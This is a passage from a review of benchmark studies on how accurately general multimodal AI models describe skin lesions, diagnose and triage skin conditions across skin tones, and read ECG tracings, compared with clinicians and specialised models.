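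With 100 cases, the margin of error on each figure is up to about 10 points, so the ranking of the models means little. The differences between features are more informative. Counting lesions is fairly easy, but it is harder to judge from a photograph whether a surface is smooth or rough. Descriptions also became less accurate as the number of affected body sites rose.

A typical error is a hallucinated finding. In the DermoBench example that scored 8.8, Gemini 2.5 Flash reported a faint, disorganised network of pigment and shiny white lines, neither of which is in the reference. Both can be warning signs of melanoma. Lingshu-32B, a medical model, described the same flat-looking lesion as slightly raised and inflamed.

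### Colour

Colour was one of the weakest features in the test by Yim and colleagues, at 56 to 66%. Some of those errors may come from the test's design. The 12 options include both "brown" and "hyperpigmentation", which overlap. When a patient had sent several photographs and the model named two different colours across them, such as pink in one and red in the next, the team recorded its answer as "combination".

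Two photographs of the same rash can differ in colour. Indoor bulbs give a warmer light than the sky, and phones adjust for this with white balance, an automatic correction that shifts all the colours to make white objects look white. A close-up filled with inflamed skin may contain nothing white or neutral for reference, and the correction can then remove some of the redness. A dermatologist in the room can compare the lesion with the skin around it, but a tight close-up may leave that skin out of the frame. *Are Multimodal LLMs Ready for Clinical Dermatology?* (2026), a study of real hospital consultations, notes that most tests use curated images that lack this variation in lighting.

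There seems to be no good measurement of how much lighting affects a general model's answers. A researcher could easily make one by photographing the same lesions under several lights, or shifting the colours of existing photographs by known amounts, and counting how often the answer changes. Colour errors are worth measuring because they can affect the diagnosis. When Wermelinger and colleagues removed features one at a time, removing "brown" worsened their classifier's performance the most.

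### Distribution

Distribution is the least tested of the three. SkinCon's 48 terms include no body sites and no arrangements such as rings or lines, so a model can answer every SkinCon question correctly without identifying where a rash is or how it is arranged.

Yim and colleagues asked models about the location and extent of skin problems. The models named the affected part of the body with 85 to 89% accuracy, but they also received the patient's message, which often includes the answer. In the sample case, the patient writes that the spots are on the back, the buttocks and the outer thighs. Even with the message, the models were only 62 to 67% accurate on how much of the body was affected, from a single spot to widespread.

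Much of the difficulty comes from framing, because a close-up usually leaves out the rest of the rash. The models in this test saw one photograph at a time, and a program combined their answers afterwards, so no model could compare a close-up with a wider view as a doctor would. A model that reports "a single lesion on the elbow" may describe the photograph correctly but miss lesions elsewhere on the patient. When the extent isn't visible, the safe answer is to say so and ask for a wider shot.

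Larger tests now include distribution. *DermaBench* (2026) provides dermatologists' labels for morphology, distribution, surface and colour on 656 photographs. *MedLesionVQA* (Yu, 2026) also includes distribution labels. The best of more than 20 models tested answered 56.2% of its questions correctly, against 61.4% for primary care physicians and 73.2% for senior specialists. These scores also cover other skills such as diagnosis, so they don't show how well models judge distribution.

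### Differences by skin tone

Most studies sort patients by the Fitzpatrick scale, whose six types range from type I skin, which burns most easily under ultraviolet light, to type VI, which burns least. Researchers often use it as a stand-in for skin colour, with I–II for white skin and V–VI for dark brown and black skin, although it matches measured colour poorly. The newer Monk scale has ten tones based on perceived colour, and *Skin Tone in the Wild* (2026) describes it as more representative. The tests below all use Fitzpatrick types.

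*Effect of Fitzpatrick Skin Type Prompting on Diagnostic Accuracy* (Bhagwat, Wittles and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in February and March 2026 on 656 photographs with biopsy-confirmed diagnoses. A model earned 3 points for listing the right diagnosis first, 2 for second, 1 for third and none for leaving it out.

| Average score on cancers (0–3) | Types I–II | Types III–IV | Types V–VI |
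|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 1.37 | 1.45 | 0.69 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.10 | 2.09 | 0.65 |

Gemini's advantage over ChatGPT on cancers disappeared on the darkest skin. That group had only 48 cancers, and Bhagwat and colleagues did not work out which diagnoses caused the drop, so a different mix of cancers could explain some of it. But the gap is too large to dismiss as chance. On benign lesions, by contrast, ChatGPT did worst on the lightest skin.

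Telling the models the patient's skin type did not significantly improve accuracy. Giving ChatGPT a skin type from the opposite end of the scale seemed to make it less accurate. Among 97 cancers, the right diagnosis dropped out of its top three in 10 cases and entered the top three in 2.

Specialised models show smaller gaps. *Skin-R1* (2025) reports accuracy between 46 and 55% across the six skin types. Accuracy was lowest on type II and dropped slightly on V and VI. The dermatologists who rated SkinGPT-4 found differences of 0.10 to 0.15 between the lightest and darkest skin.

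DermoBench's fairness score is a model's accuracy on its worst skin-type group as a percentage of its accuracy on its best. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 80, clinicians 94 and the general model Qwen2.5-VL-72B 97. The score measures only how even accuracy is across groups, so a model that is right 30% of the time on every group would score 100.

These results all concern diagnosis or overall quality, so they don't show whether models describe lesions less accurately on dark skin, for example by missing redness that looks violet or brown. Researchers could test this with DermaBench, whose photographs cover all six skin types and have feature labels.

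### A ring-shaped rash with one wrong feature

Suppose a patient photographs a red, ring-shaped plaque on the forearm, 4 cm across, with a raised, scaly edge and a clearer centre. Ringworm should be the first diagnosis to consider. Other possibilities are nummular eczema, which forms itchy, coin-shaped patches, and granuloma annulare, a usually harmless condition that forms smooth rings.

Now suppose the model misses the scale and calls the edge smooth, but describes everything else correctly. The percentages below are invented to show the effect of this error, and assume that scale is visible in 90% of ringworm and eczema cases, 5% of granuloma annulare cases and half of all other cases.

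| Condition | Before considering the surface | Edge described as scaly | Edge described as smooth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ringworm | 50% | 61% | 19% |
| Nummular eczema | 25% | 31% | 9% |
| Granuloma annulare | 15% | 1% | 53% |
| Anything else | 10% | 7% | 19% |

One wrong word moves granuloma annulare from last to first in the ranking of diagnoses. Other mistakes would matter less. Calling the ring brown instead of red would hardly change the order, since ringworm can look brown on darker skin.

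DermoBench's formula would penalise the error only slightly. If the reference description had ten claims and the model contradicted only the one about scale, it would score 85 out of 100, more than the clinicians averaged. SkinCon's labels cannot record the ring, so the correct description becomes plaque, redness and scale, the same three labels Ru and colleagues use for psoriasis in their example prompt.

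Wermelinger and colleagues found that removing any single feature made little difference to their classifier, but it only had to choose among nine broad groups. Ringworm, eczema and granuloma annulare would probably all fall into the largest group, inflammatory disease. Telling them apart matters because a steroid cream, a common treatment for granuloma annulare, can make ringworm look better while letting it spread. A doctor can check for ringworm by examining scale from the skin under a microscope, but not with only the model's description to work from.

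## Naming skin conditions and judging their urgency from photographs

Published scores for identifying skin conditions from photographs vary widely. In tests from 2026, OpenAI's models alone scored from 25% to 93%, and the newest of them, GPT-6 Astra, scored 42%. Much of the spread comes from which patients the researchers chose, how they took the photographs and how they marked the answers. Researchers have tested urgency judgments less, and a model can judge urgency correctly while misidentifying the condition.

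### Hospital consultations at Yale

The test closest to ordinary hospital work is *Are Multimodal LLMs Ready for Clinical Dermatology?*, which a Yale team published in May 2026. The team collected 5,811 consultations from 2014 to 2023 in which hospital doctors had asked dermatologists for advice, along with 46,405 photographs, about eight per case. For 2,351 of the consultations, the team also had the referring doctor's note. It used the dermatologists' diagnoses as the correct answers.

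Five models each proposed up to three diagnoses. GPT-4.1 was the only commercial model. The other four were small models that anyone can download: the general model InternVL, the medical models LLaVA-Med and MedGemma, and SkinGPT-4, which is built for skin. The team also ran them on three public collections: SCIN, Fitzpatrick17k and the online skin atlas DermNet. A language model judged which answers matched the reference diagnoses for 2,000 cases sampled from each collection. The table gives top-3 accuracy in percent.

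| Model | DermNet | Fitzpatrick17k | SCIN | Hospital, photographs only | Hospital, photographs and notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 42.25 | 32.35 | 48.60 | 24.65 | 38.93 |
| MedGemma-4B | 26.55 | 20.00 | 39.50 | 13.35 | 28.75 |
| InternVL | 7.70 | 4.15 | 20.25 | 8.25 | 21.45 |
| LLaVA-Med | 5.50 | 8.10 | 7.75 | 4.10 | 27.45 |
| SkinGPT-4 | 2.55 | 3.10 | 11.05 | 1.50 | 6.10 |

GPT-4.1's accuracy on hospital photographs was half its accuracy on SCIN. The team concludes that public benchmarks substantially overestimate what these models can do in a clinic. This conclusion holds for GPT-4.1 and MedGemma, the two that could do the task reasonably well to begin with. It is less clear for InternVL, which did slightly better on hospital photographs than on DermNet and about twice as well as on Fitzpatrick17k.

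The true figures are probably a few points higher, because the automated judge was too strict. Three dermatologists checked a subset of the small models' answers, and the judge had rejected a little under a fifth of those they accepted, while seldom accepting one they rejected. However, accuracy may be lower on photographs sent by family doctors or emergency departments, since some of the test photographs came from the dermatology team and may be of better quality.

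The models were not the newest even when the study appeared. GPT-4.1 dates from 2025, and InternVL has 2 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. A stronger model would very likely score higher, so the absolute scores are a poor guide to how well the models of late 2026 perform. The gap in scores between public and hospital photographs may last longer, because it depends on the patients as well as the model.

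### What the referring doctor's notes add and spoil

Adding notes to the photographs helped every model. LLaVA-Med rose from 4% to 27%, and most of its new correct answers must have come from the notes, since it got so few right from the photographs alone. The Yale team didn't test notes alone, so it is hard to tell how much the photographs contributed once the notes were added.

Some notes suggested a diagnosis, and the team called these leading. Leading notes raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 23% to 47%, while notes that only described the patient raised it from 24% to 32%. When the referring doctor's guess is correct, a model is scored as correct for repeating it.

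The same notes turned some right answers into wrong ones. The paper reports "degradation" rates of up to 84%, which it describes as the proportion of cases that the added context made worse. The arithmetic works only if the rates are shares of the cases that a model had already got right from the photographs. SkinGPT-4's 84% is 16 of 19 such cases, in a group of about a thousand. For GPT-4.1, the published rates convert into shares of all cases as follows.

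| GPT-4.1, percentage of all cases | Notes without a suggested diagnosis | Notes with a suggested diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Right from photographs alone | 23.5 | 23.1 |
| Right before, wrong with the note | −7.7 | −5.3 |
| Wrong before, right with the note | +16.4 | +28.8 |
| Right with the note | 32.2 | 46.6 |

A descriptive note made GPT-4.1's answer wrong in about one case in 13 (the second row) and corrected it in about one in six, so it helped on average. Some of the losses may be ordinary variation, since a model can answer differently when asked twice. The rates also pool correct suggestions with incorrect ones, so they don't show how often a model repeats a referring doctor's mistake, which matters most for safety.

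The models did at least as well with a dermatologist's brief version of the referring doctor's question as with the original text, and GPT-4.1 reached 43% with the brief version. However, the dermatologist wrote it while logging the case and may have known by then which details mattered.

### Finding the urgent cases

Exact names matter less if a model can pick out the patients who need to be seen quickly. The Yale team measured this indirectly, using a language model to check the dermatologists' and the tested models' diagnoses against a list of dangerous skin conditions. A tested model got credit for a severe case if its answer also counted as severe. By this standard, 44% of the hospital cases were severe, compared with 19 to 20% in the public collections.

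| Hospital cases | Sensitivity, photographs only | Specificity, photographs only | Sensitivity with notes | Specificity with notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.4% | 73.2% | 59.1% | 59.5% |
| MedGemma-4B | 45.6% | 61.1% | 60.6% | 51.9% |
| LLaVA-Med | 23.2% | 74.7% | 64.5% | 49.2% |

If a system flagged patients at random, its sensitivity and specificity would add up to 100%. The sum is 119% for GPT-4.1 with notes and 114% for LLaVA-Med, so LLaVA-Med's higher sensitivity comes largely from flagging more patients. Among 100 hospital patients like these, GPT-4.1 with notes would flag 26 of the 44 severe cases, miss 18, and flag 23 of the 56 patients whose cases are not severe.

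The team thinks triage may suit current models better than diagnosis does, with a human checking the results, but argues against using them where dangerous disease is plausible. The evidence seems to support this warning better than the case for triage. GPT-4.1's sensitivity was even lower on the public collections, at 16% on SCIN. Given only hospital photographs, it named severe diseases correctly less often than mild ones (19.5% against 28.6%).

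### Specific descriptions and correct diagnoses

To see why answers failed, three dermatologists rated a sample of answers from the four downloadable models, but none from GPT-4.1. They scored each answer from 1 to 5 on how well it addressed the question, how accurate its medical statements were and how specifically it described visible features relevant to the diagnosis.

Right and wrong answers differed most in specificity. On hospital photographs, MedGemma's correct answers averaged 4.25 for specificity and its incorrect answers averaged 1.23. The gap was much smaller for truthfulness (4.50 against 3.36) and for addressing the question (5.00 against 4.64). A typical wrong answer was relevant and medically sound but vague about what was in the picture. The Yale team concludes that the main bottleneck is extracting visual features, and that better reasoning alone is unlikely to fix it.

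That fits the weak lesion descriptions that Ru and colleagues measured, but the evidence is weaker than the size of the gap suggests. The accuracy figures imply about 30 answers per model, so MedGemma's average for correct answers is based on perhaps eight. The measure is also partly circular. If raters look for detail relevant to the diagnosis, an answer with the wrong diagnosis will tend to lose marks even when its description is precise. All four models are also small, so a larger model's mistakes could have other causes.

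### Two hundred biopsied lesions

In October 2026, the dermatologist Magnus Lynch tested two much newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, in *A 10-year-old CNN outperforms frontier LLMs for skin cancer diagnosis* (Lynch, 2026). Each model received an ordinary close-up and a dermoscopic image of each of 200 lesions, drawn at random from the public dataset MILK10k. A biopsy had confirmed every diagnosis. The models chose among six diagnoses or answered "unsure".

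Lynch compared them with Inception v3, an image-recognition network that Google published in 2015 and that can't read or write text. He trained it further for about 20 minutes on 68,011 skin images, after removing every photograph of the patients whose lesions were in the test.

| Diagnosis | Lesions | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 | Inception v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma | 30 | 8 | 11 | 13 |
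| Basal cell carcinoma | 25 | 25 | 18 | 24 |
| Squamous cell carcinoma | 25 | 12 | 5 | 16 |
| Actinic keratosis (rough patch from sun damage) | 20 | 10 | 12 | 9 |
| Mole | 50 | 16 | 33 | 37 |
| Seborrhoeic keratosis (harmless warty growth) | 50 | 13 | 6 | 26 |
| All lesions, first choice | 200 | 84 | 85 | 125 |
| All lesions, first or second choice | 200 | 134 | 138 | 173 |

The old network's lead of 20 percentage points is too large to be due to chance. On melanoma alone, with only 30 cases, the three are too close to rank.

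GPT-6 Astra identified every basal cell carcinoma, but it gave that diagnosis for 75 lesions and was right about only 25. Of the other 50, 14 were melanomas. Claude Fable 5.1 favoured actinic keratosis, which it named 53 times and got right 12 times. A model that gives one answer too often will score well on that disease and badly on the ones it confuses with it, so the breakdown by disease is more useful than the total.

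Studies of older OpenAI models had similar results. Frederickson, Adunyah and Wang (2026) tested GPT-5.2 on 460 lesions from MILK10k and found moderate performance, with no sign of a decline on darker skin. *Evaluating GPT-4o for Automated Classification of Skin Lesions Using the HAM10000 Dataset* (2026) reports that GPT-4o had notable difficulty even when choosing from a fixed set of classes.

Lynch's test has limits. He ran it alone and published it on his laboratory's website. The models got no age, body site or history, so they worked without information on whether a mole had changed, and the six options left out most of what a patient might have. Every lesion, including the harmless ones, had worried a doctor enough to biopsy it, so an ordinary freckle or mole would probably be easier. The network also had an advantage because its training images came from the same international archive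 that released MILK10k. These limits don't explain away the gap, since the language models saw the same pictures, but the result applies to suspicious growths seen partly through a dermoscope, and much less to a phone picture of a rash.

### Errors that reassure and errors that alarm

Lynch also asked the language models whether each lesion could be discharged with no treatment, biopsy or follow-up. He judged that the 100 moles and seborrhoeic keratoses among the 200 lesions could be.

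One of the unsafe lesions was an early invasive melanoma on an ear, less than 0.8 mm thick. Both language models classified it as a seborrhoeic keratosis and advised discharge, while the network classified it as a melanoma. Another patient had a seborrhoeic keratosis on the leg. Both language models classified it as an actinic keratosis and advised against discharge, which would have led to an unnecessary appointment. A plain accuracy score gives both misdiagnoses the same weight.

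The network performed better, but it gave a harmless name to nearly half of all the melanomas. Of the 17 it got wrong, it called 8 a mole and 6 a seborrhoeic keratosis. GPT-6 Astra's most common mistake was calling a melanoma a basal cell carcinoma, which would at least send the patient to a doctor. That mistake could still cause delay, because basal cell carcinoma rarely spreads and usually gets less urgent treatment. In one such case GPT-6 Astra was 95% confident.

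A system can avoid discharging anyone whose lesion has an estimated chance of cancer above, say, 2%, even if its first diagnosis is harmless. This will produce many false alarms. Choosing that threshold is a medical decision, and it already affects patients. DERM, a specialised skin cancer reader, discharges patients with harmless lesions without a dermatologist across 18 NHS trusts, according to *NHS South East rolls out skin cancer AI that discharges patients alone* (Stanciuc, 2026).

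### How doctors do on difficult lesions

A study by Anriot and colleagues in *JAMA Dermatology* provides a human benchmark for lesions like these. LaGrego (2026) reports in *Expert Dermatologists Outperform AI Foundation Models in Real-World Skin Cancer Diagnosis* that 652 physicians worked on 1,117 cases, which deliberately included rare and difficult lesions. Each case had the patient's details, the lesion's history, an ordinary photograph and a dermoscopic image, and there were nine diagnostic categories.

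The AI systems in this study were an early image network and two versions of PanDerm, a model trained on large collections of skin images. None is a general language model, so the results are not direct evidence about GPT or Claude.

| Reader | Accuracy across nine categories |
|---|---|
| Doctors with over 10 years of dermoscopy experience | 74.2% |
| PanDerm, dermoscopic image only | 72.2% |
| PanDerm, with photographs and patient details | 66.3% |
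| All physicians | 65.9% |
| Doctors with under 1 year of dermoscopy experience | 59.1% |
| Early image network | 56.7% |

Even beginner doctors were right 59% of the time with nine categories to choose from. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 were right 42% of the time with only six, which looks poor by comparison, although the doctors had patient histories that Lynch withheld from the models, and the lesions were different.

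PanDerm was much better at separating malignant from benign lesions than at naming them. On that task its balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, was 0.82, against 0.65 for the physicians. Its specificity was 94%, which implies a sensitivity of about 70%, so it raised few false alarms but missed about three in ten cancers. Expert dermatologists missed fewer. Whether PanDerm is better than the experts depends on how many unnecessary biopsies are acceptable to avoid one missed cancer.

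### Psoriasis in 93% of photographs

The highest score for a general model comes from a study of a narrower question. *Evaluation of multimodal large language models for psoriasis diagnosis* (Boostani, Gisondi and colleagues, 2026) used 303 photographs from 160 patients at Semmelweis University in Budapest. Of these, 163 showed psoriasis and 140 showed conditions that resemble it, such as eczema and ringworm. The researchers gave each model a photograph with no medical history and asked, "Can you guess the most likely diagnosis?"

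| Model | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 93.1% | 93.3% | 92.9% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 90.1% | 89.0% | 91.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 83.6% | 78.0% | 90.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61.5% | 37.8% | 89.3% |

Gemini's 61.5% is weak, because answering "psoriasis" every time would have scored 54%. ChatGPT-5's result is strong, and the model gave the same diagnosis both times for every photograph in a 30-case repeat test. The researchers rated its treatment advice as appropriate in 84% of the psoriasis cases it recognised.

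The photographs were about as easy to read as clinical photographs get. A professional photographer took them with a good camera, under controlled lighting, 15 to 30 cm from the skin. About three-quarters of the psoriasis was moderate or severe, nearly nine-tenths was the common plaque form, and all the psoriasis patients had light or medium skin (Fitzpatrick types II and III). Three dermatologists who looked at the same photographs got every one right.

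Psoriasis would be less common among cases in a clinic than in the study, so a larger share of ChatGPT-5's psoriasis diagnoses would be wrong. If 5% of rashes were psoriasis and the model kept the same sensitivity and specificity, about 41% of its psoriasis diagnoses would be right, compared with 94% in the study.

### Why the scores differ

Part of the gap between 93% and 42% comes from how the answers were scored. Boostani and colleagues asked an open question but scored each answer only as psoriasis or not psoriasis, so a model that mistook contact dermatitis for seborrhoeic dermatitis would still have been marked correct. In Lynch's test, every such confusion between similar conditions counted as an error.

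The same reader scores lower when there are more options to choose from. *Digital technologies in psoriasis management* describes an image network that was 92.3% accurate at separating psoriasis from everything else and 88.5% accurate when it also had to tell eczema and lichen planus apart. The average for 230 dermatologists fell similarly, from 86.7% to 82.1%. Going from two options to four lowered accuracy by only four or five points, so the number of options can't account for most of the gap.

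The range of diagnoses a model must choose between may matter more for cancer. Boostani and colleagues cite earlier work in which general models separated melanoma from moles with up to 96.5% sensitivity. GPT-6 Astra, a much newer model, named only 8 of the 30 melanomas in Lynch's study. When moles are the only alternative, a model can label any abnormal-looking lesion as melanoma, but that shortcut fails when basal cell and squamous cell carcinomas are also included.

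Poor photographs can't be the main reason for the poor hospital results, although the Yale team mentions variable lighting, inconsistent framing and distracting backgrounds. GPT-4.1 got its best score in the whole study on SCIN, whose contributors photographed themselves with their own phones, and it did worse on the photographs in DermNet's atlas. SCIN's lists of labels may have made a match easier, and its cases are mostly everyday complaints.

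The remaining explanation is case mix, meaning which diseases the patients have and how advanced they are. Severity alone explains little. If severe disease had been as rare at the Yale hospital as it is in SCIN, and GPT-4.1's accuracy on severe cases and on mild cases had stayed the same, its overall accuracy would have risen only from about 25% to 27%. The particular diseases probably matter more. The Yale team points to drug reactions, which are common in hospital, and to cases with many plausible causes.

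Google researchers have tried to correct for case mix. In *Closing the AI generalisation gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences*, Rikhye, Loh and colleagues (2025) examined whether a skin model developed on telemedicine cases still worked in a new setting, with photographs from both patients and clinicians.

Lynch's results by diagnosis make it possible to see how strong the effect can be. Take two invented clinics, each with 100 patients. One treats older people with sun damage and sees 60 basal cell carcinomas, 10 squamous cell carcinomas, 10 actinic keratoses, 10 moles, 5 melanomas and 5 seborrhoeic keratoses. The other checks moles and sees 80 of them, along with 10 seborrhoeic keratoses, 4 basal cell carcinomas and 2 each of the rest. If every model keeps the accuracy it had on each diagnosis, the totals come out like this:

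| Model | Lynch's 200 lesions | Sun-damage clinic | Mole clinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 42% | 76% | 35% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 42% | 60% | 59% |
| Inception v3 | 62% | 81% | 71% |

The two language models tie in Lynch's test, but GPT-6 Astra leads by 16 points in the first clinic and trails by 24 in the second. The last column is probably too low for all three, because the ordinary moles in a real clinic would be easier to diagnose than the biopsied ones. A clinic that knows how common each diagnosis is among its patients can repeat this calculation only if a study publishes accuracy for each diagnosis, not just the total.

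## Accuracy on whole ECG tracings

On every ECG, doctors check the heart's rate and rhythm, the axis (the overall direction in which the electrical signal travels), the lengths of the intervals, and the shape of the ST segment and T wave. Two studies published in 2026 asked general models about each of these features separately, so their results show which parts of a tracing the models can read.

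### Two tests, question by question

*Artificial Intelligence for Biomedical Diagnostics* (Stelling, Kraus and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 13 tracings in March 2026. The researchers showed each tracing to each model five times, in a new conversation each time, and asked it to choose from fixed answers. That gave 65 answers per model for each question. The table shows the percentage of correct answers next to the score a reader would get by always giving the most common answer.

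| Question | Always the commonest answer | ERNIE 5.0 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | ChatGPT-5.3 | Grok 4.1 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QRS narrow or wide | 84.6 | 78.5 | 87.7 | 90.8 | 78.5 | 66.2 |
| Rhythm regular or irregular | 84.6 | 80.0 | 83.1 | 83.1 | 66.2 | 67.7 |
| Axis | 76.9 | 72.3 | 72.3 | 73.8 | 61.5 | 58.5 |
| P wave and PR interval | 76.9 | 61.5 | 63.1 | 72.3 | 55.4 | 60.0 |
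| Corrected QT interval | 69.2 | 60.0 | 40.0 | 38.5 | 67.7 | 41.5 |
| ST segment and T wave | 61.5 | 36.9 | 41.5 | 27.7 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| All six questions | 75.6 | 64.9 | 64.6 | 64.4 | 58.2 | 52.3 |

No model scored higher overall than it would have by always giving the most common answer to each question. Only ChatGPT-5.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro beat that baseline on any question, and only on the width of the QRS complex. With just 13 tracings, Stelling and colleagues put the margin of error at about 24 percentage points either way for a score near 50%, so the table can't rank the models. They also decided the correct answers themselves, starting from existing clinical readings, and none of them lists a cardiology department among their affiliations.

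*Performance of Vision-Enabled Large Language Models in Image-Based Electrocardiogram Interpretation* (Soubh, Rasenack and colleagues, 2026) tested older models on more tracings, with a stronger answer key. The 70 tracings came from consecutive patients on a heart rhythm ward in Göttingen, Germany. Two physicians read them independently and agreed on 97% of the answers. In July and August 2025, the team asked ChatGPT-4, ChatGPT-5, Gemini 2.5, Microsoft Copilot, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4.1 nine questions about each tracing. ChatGPT-5 did best overall.

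| Finding | Tracings that have it | ChatGPT-5 found | ChatGPT-5 false alarms | Range found by the six models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide QRS complex | 25 | 15 | 11 | 9–21 |
| Long corrected QT interval | 22 | 5 | 3 | 0–10 |
| ST change suggesting poor blood supply | 14 | 2 | 1 | 0–3 |
| Abnormal axis | 12 | 8 | 14 | 0–8 |
| Extra beats from the lower chambers | 10 | 1 | 0 | 0–1 |
| First-degree AV block | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0–2 |

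ChatGPT-5 answered 78% of the questions correctly, while always giving the most common answer would have scored 79%. It was 87% accurate on first-degree AV block only because it answered "no" for all 70 tracings.

### Rate, rhythm and axis

The models read heart rate poorly, although it should be easier to read than the PR interval, going by the earlier pixel arithmetic. Stelling and colleagues found average errors of 14.8 beats per minute for ChatGPT-5.3, 17.5 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 19.2 for Claude Opus 4.6, 31.7 for ERNIE 5.0 and 46.7 for Grok 4.1. On a 10-second strip, miscounting one beat changes the estimate by 6 beats per minute, so even the smallest of these errors equals two or three miscounted beats. That is enough to turn a normal rate of 90 into a fast one of 105.

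The two largest errors, from ERNIE and Grok, suggest that these models were barely reading the heart rate. The true rates ran from 50 to 160, with an average of about 105. If they were spread evenly over that range, answering 105 every time would give an average error of about 30. ERNIE did no better than that, and Grok did much worse.

A model can score fairly well on rhythm while missing abnormal rhythms. Nine of the Göttingen patients had atrial fibrillation, which raises the risk of stroke. In this condition the upper chambers quiver instead of beating, so the P waves disappear and the spikes come at irregular intervals. Copilot and Claude Sonnet 4 each found one of the nine cases, and the other four models found none. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 81% on rhythm, the same score it would have got by answering "sinus rhythm", the normal rhythm, every time.

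Soubh and colleagues also tested PULSE-7B, a much smaller open model already trained on ECG images. With a short prompt, its balanced accuracy on atrial fibrillation was 81%, where 50% is chance. Nine cases are too few for a precise estimate, but they are enough to show that the images contain the information a model needs to recognise the rhythm.

The axis requires a less precise judgement, since a reader can estimate it from whether the QRS complex points up or down in a few limb leads. ChatGPT-5 found 8 of the 12 abnormal axes in Göttingen, its best result on any finding, but it also gave 14 false positives. Neither Claude model found any of the 12.

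### Intervals

QRS width was the easiest feature to read in the 13-tracing study. Stelling and colleagues suggest that converting an image into tokens preserves QRS width better than subtler features, and that a reader can judge it from any single lead. In the Göttingen study, though, ChatGPT-4 called the QRS complex wide in 62 of the 70 tracings, when it was wide in only 25.

Paper speed is one possible reason. The German machine ran its paper at 50 mm per second, twice the usual speed elsewhere, and the prompt included this information. A normal QRS complex of 90 ms is 4.5 mm long at that speed, and a reader who assumed 25 mm per second would measure it as 180 ms. But the same mistake would also make almost every PR interval look long, and ChatGPT-4 reported first-degree AV block in only six tracings, so if it did use the wrong scale, it did not do so consistently.

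The two studies differ on the PR interval because only one tested its length. Stelling and colleagues let the models choose between a normal interval, invisible P waves and P waves of varying shape, with no option for a long interval. Soubh and colleagues asked directly about first-degree AV block, and four of the six models missed all nine cases. Image size probably doesn't fully explain these misses. At the resolution of the Göttingen files, 200 ms covered about 118 pixels before the companies' software resized the images, roughly four times as many as in the worked example of a 1,500-pixel strip.

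The corrected QT interval is harder still, because it combines two measurements. Bazett's formula, which the Göttingen team used, divides the QT interval by the square root of the time between beats in seconds. If a patient's heart rate is 100 and the QT interval is 340 ms, the beats are 0.6 seconds apart and the corrected value is 340 ÷ √0.6, or 439 ms, which is normal. A model that measures the QT interval perfectly but reads the heart rate as 115 gets 471 ms and wrongly reports a prolonged interval. ChatGPT-5.3's average heart rate error was 15 beats per minute.

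The Göttingen models usually erred in the other direction, by missing long QT intervals. Copilot and Claude Sonnet 4 found none of the 22, and ChatGPT-4 found the most, 10. Long QT intervals can lead to life-threatening heart rhythms, and several common drugs cause them.

### ST segment and T wave

The models scored lowest on the 13-tracing study's question about the ST segment and T wave, which they answered correctly 20.0 to 41.5% of the time. It had five possible answers, so random guessing would score 20%.

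Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.1 each scored exactly 20%, with 13 right answers out of 65. Eight of the 13 tracings had normal ST segments and T waves, and these accounted for 40 of the answers. Each model therefore got at least 27 of those 40 wrong, so its errors must have included many false alarms or refusals to judge.

The Göttingen models had the opposite problem. Copilot and Claude Sonnet 4 reported no ST change in any tracing, and no model found more than 3 of the 14 real changes. Gemini 2.5 found 3 but also reported changes in 13 tracings that had none. The two studies used different models and patients, but they also asked different questions. One gave the models a list of mostly abnormal findings to choose from, and the other asked a yes-or-no question about changes "suggestive of myocardial ischemia". If the form of the question can change the answers that much, the models are probably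 using little information from the tracing itself.

### Five readings of the same tracing

In most ECG studies, models are asked each question once. Stelling and colleagues repeated each question to measure consistency with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 when a model always gives the same answer to the same tracing and 0 when its answers agree no more often than by chance.

ERNIE 5.0 had the highest overall accuracy (64.9%) but the lowest consistency (average kappa 0.03). Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest accuracy (52.3%) and the highest consistency (0.73). ChatGPT-5.3 did fairly well on both (64.4% and 0.61). Gemini 3.1 Pro was as accurate as ChatGPT-5.3 but less consistent (0.51), and Grok 4.1 did poorly on both measures (58.2% and 0.20).

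ERNIE's kappa was near zero, which means that its five answers about one tracing were hardly more alike than its answers about different tracings. Its answers therefore barely depended on which ECG it was shown. A model like that can still score well if it often answers "normal" and most of the tracings are normal.

Kappa can be similarly misleading when one answer dominates. ChatGPT-5.3 scored 83% on rhythm with a kappa of only 0.13. If a model answers "regular" almost every time, its answers vary so little that one or two different ones pull kappa close to zero, even though the answers nearly always match. Stelling and colleagues therefore recommend publishing the spread of answers along with kappa.

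Asking several times and taking the majority answer can help a model whose errors vary, but not one that repeats the same error. Claude Opus 4.6's rhythm answers had a kappa of 0.94 and were right 68% of the time, which implies that it misread about four of the 13 tracings in the same way on nearly every run. A model's score also depends on how repeated answers are counted. Stelling and colleagues cite a 2024 test in which GPT-4V got 84% of multiple-choice ECG questions right if one correct answer in three attempts was enough, but 53% if all three had to be correct.

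### Sorting normal from abnormal

A model that can't measure intervals might still detect that a tracing is abnormal. Ahammad, Abbott and Dorraki (2026) tested this in *Physiology-Aware CNN and Zero-Shot Multimodal LLMs for ECG Image Classification*. They ran each model three times on 1,488 tracings from a Chinese hospital, about half of them abnormal, and measured the area under the curve (AUC). AUC is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen abnormal tracing a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one, so random guessing gives 0.5.

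GPT-5.2, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored between 0.51 and 0.53. Drawing the ECG grid behind the traces made almost no difference. With the grid, GPT-5.2 called 83% of the abnormal tracings abnormal, but the published precision implies that it also called 83% of the normal ones abnormal.

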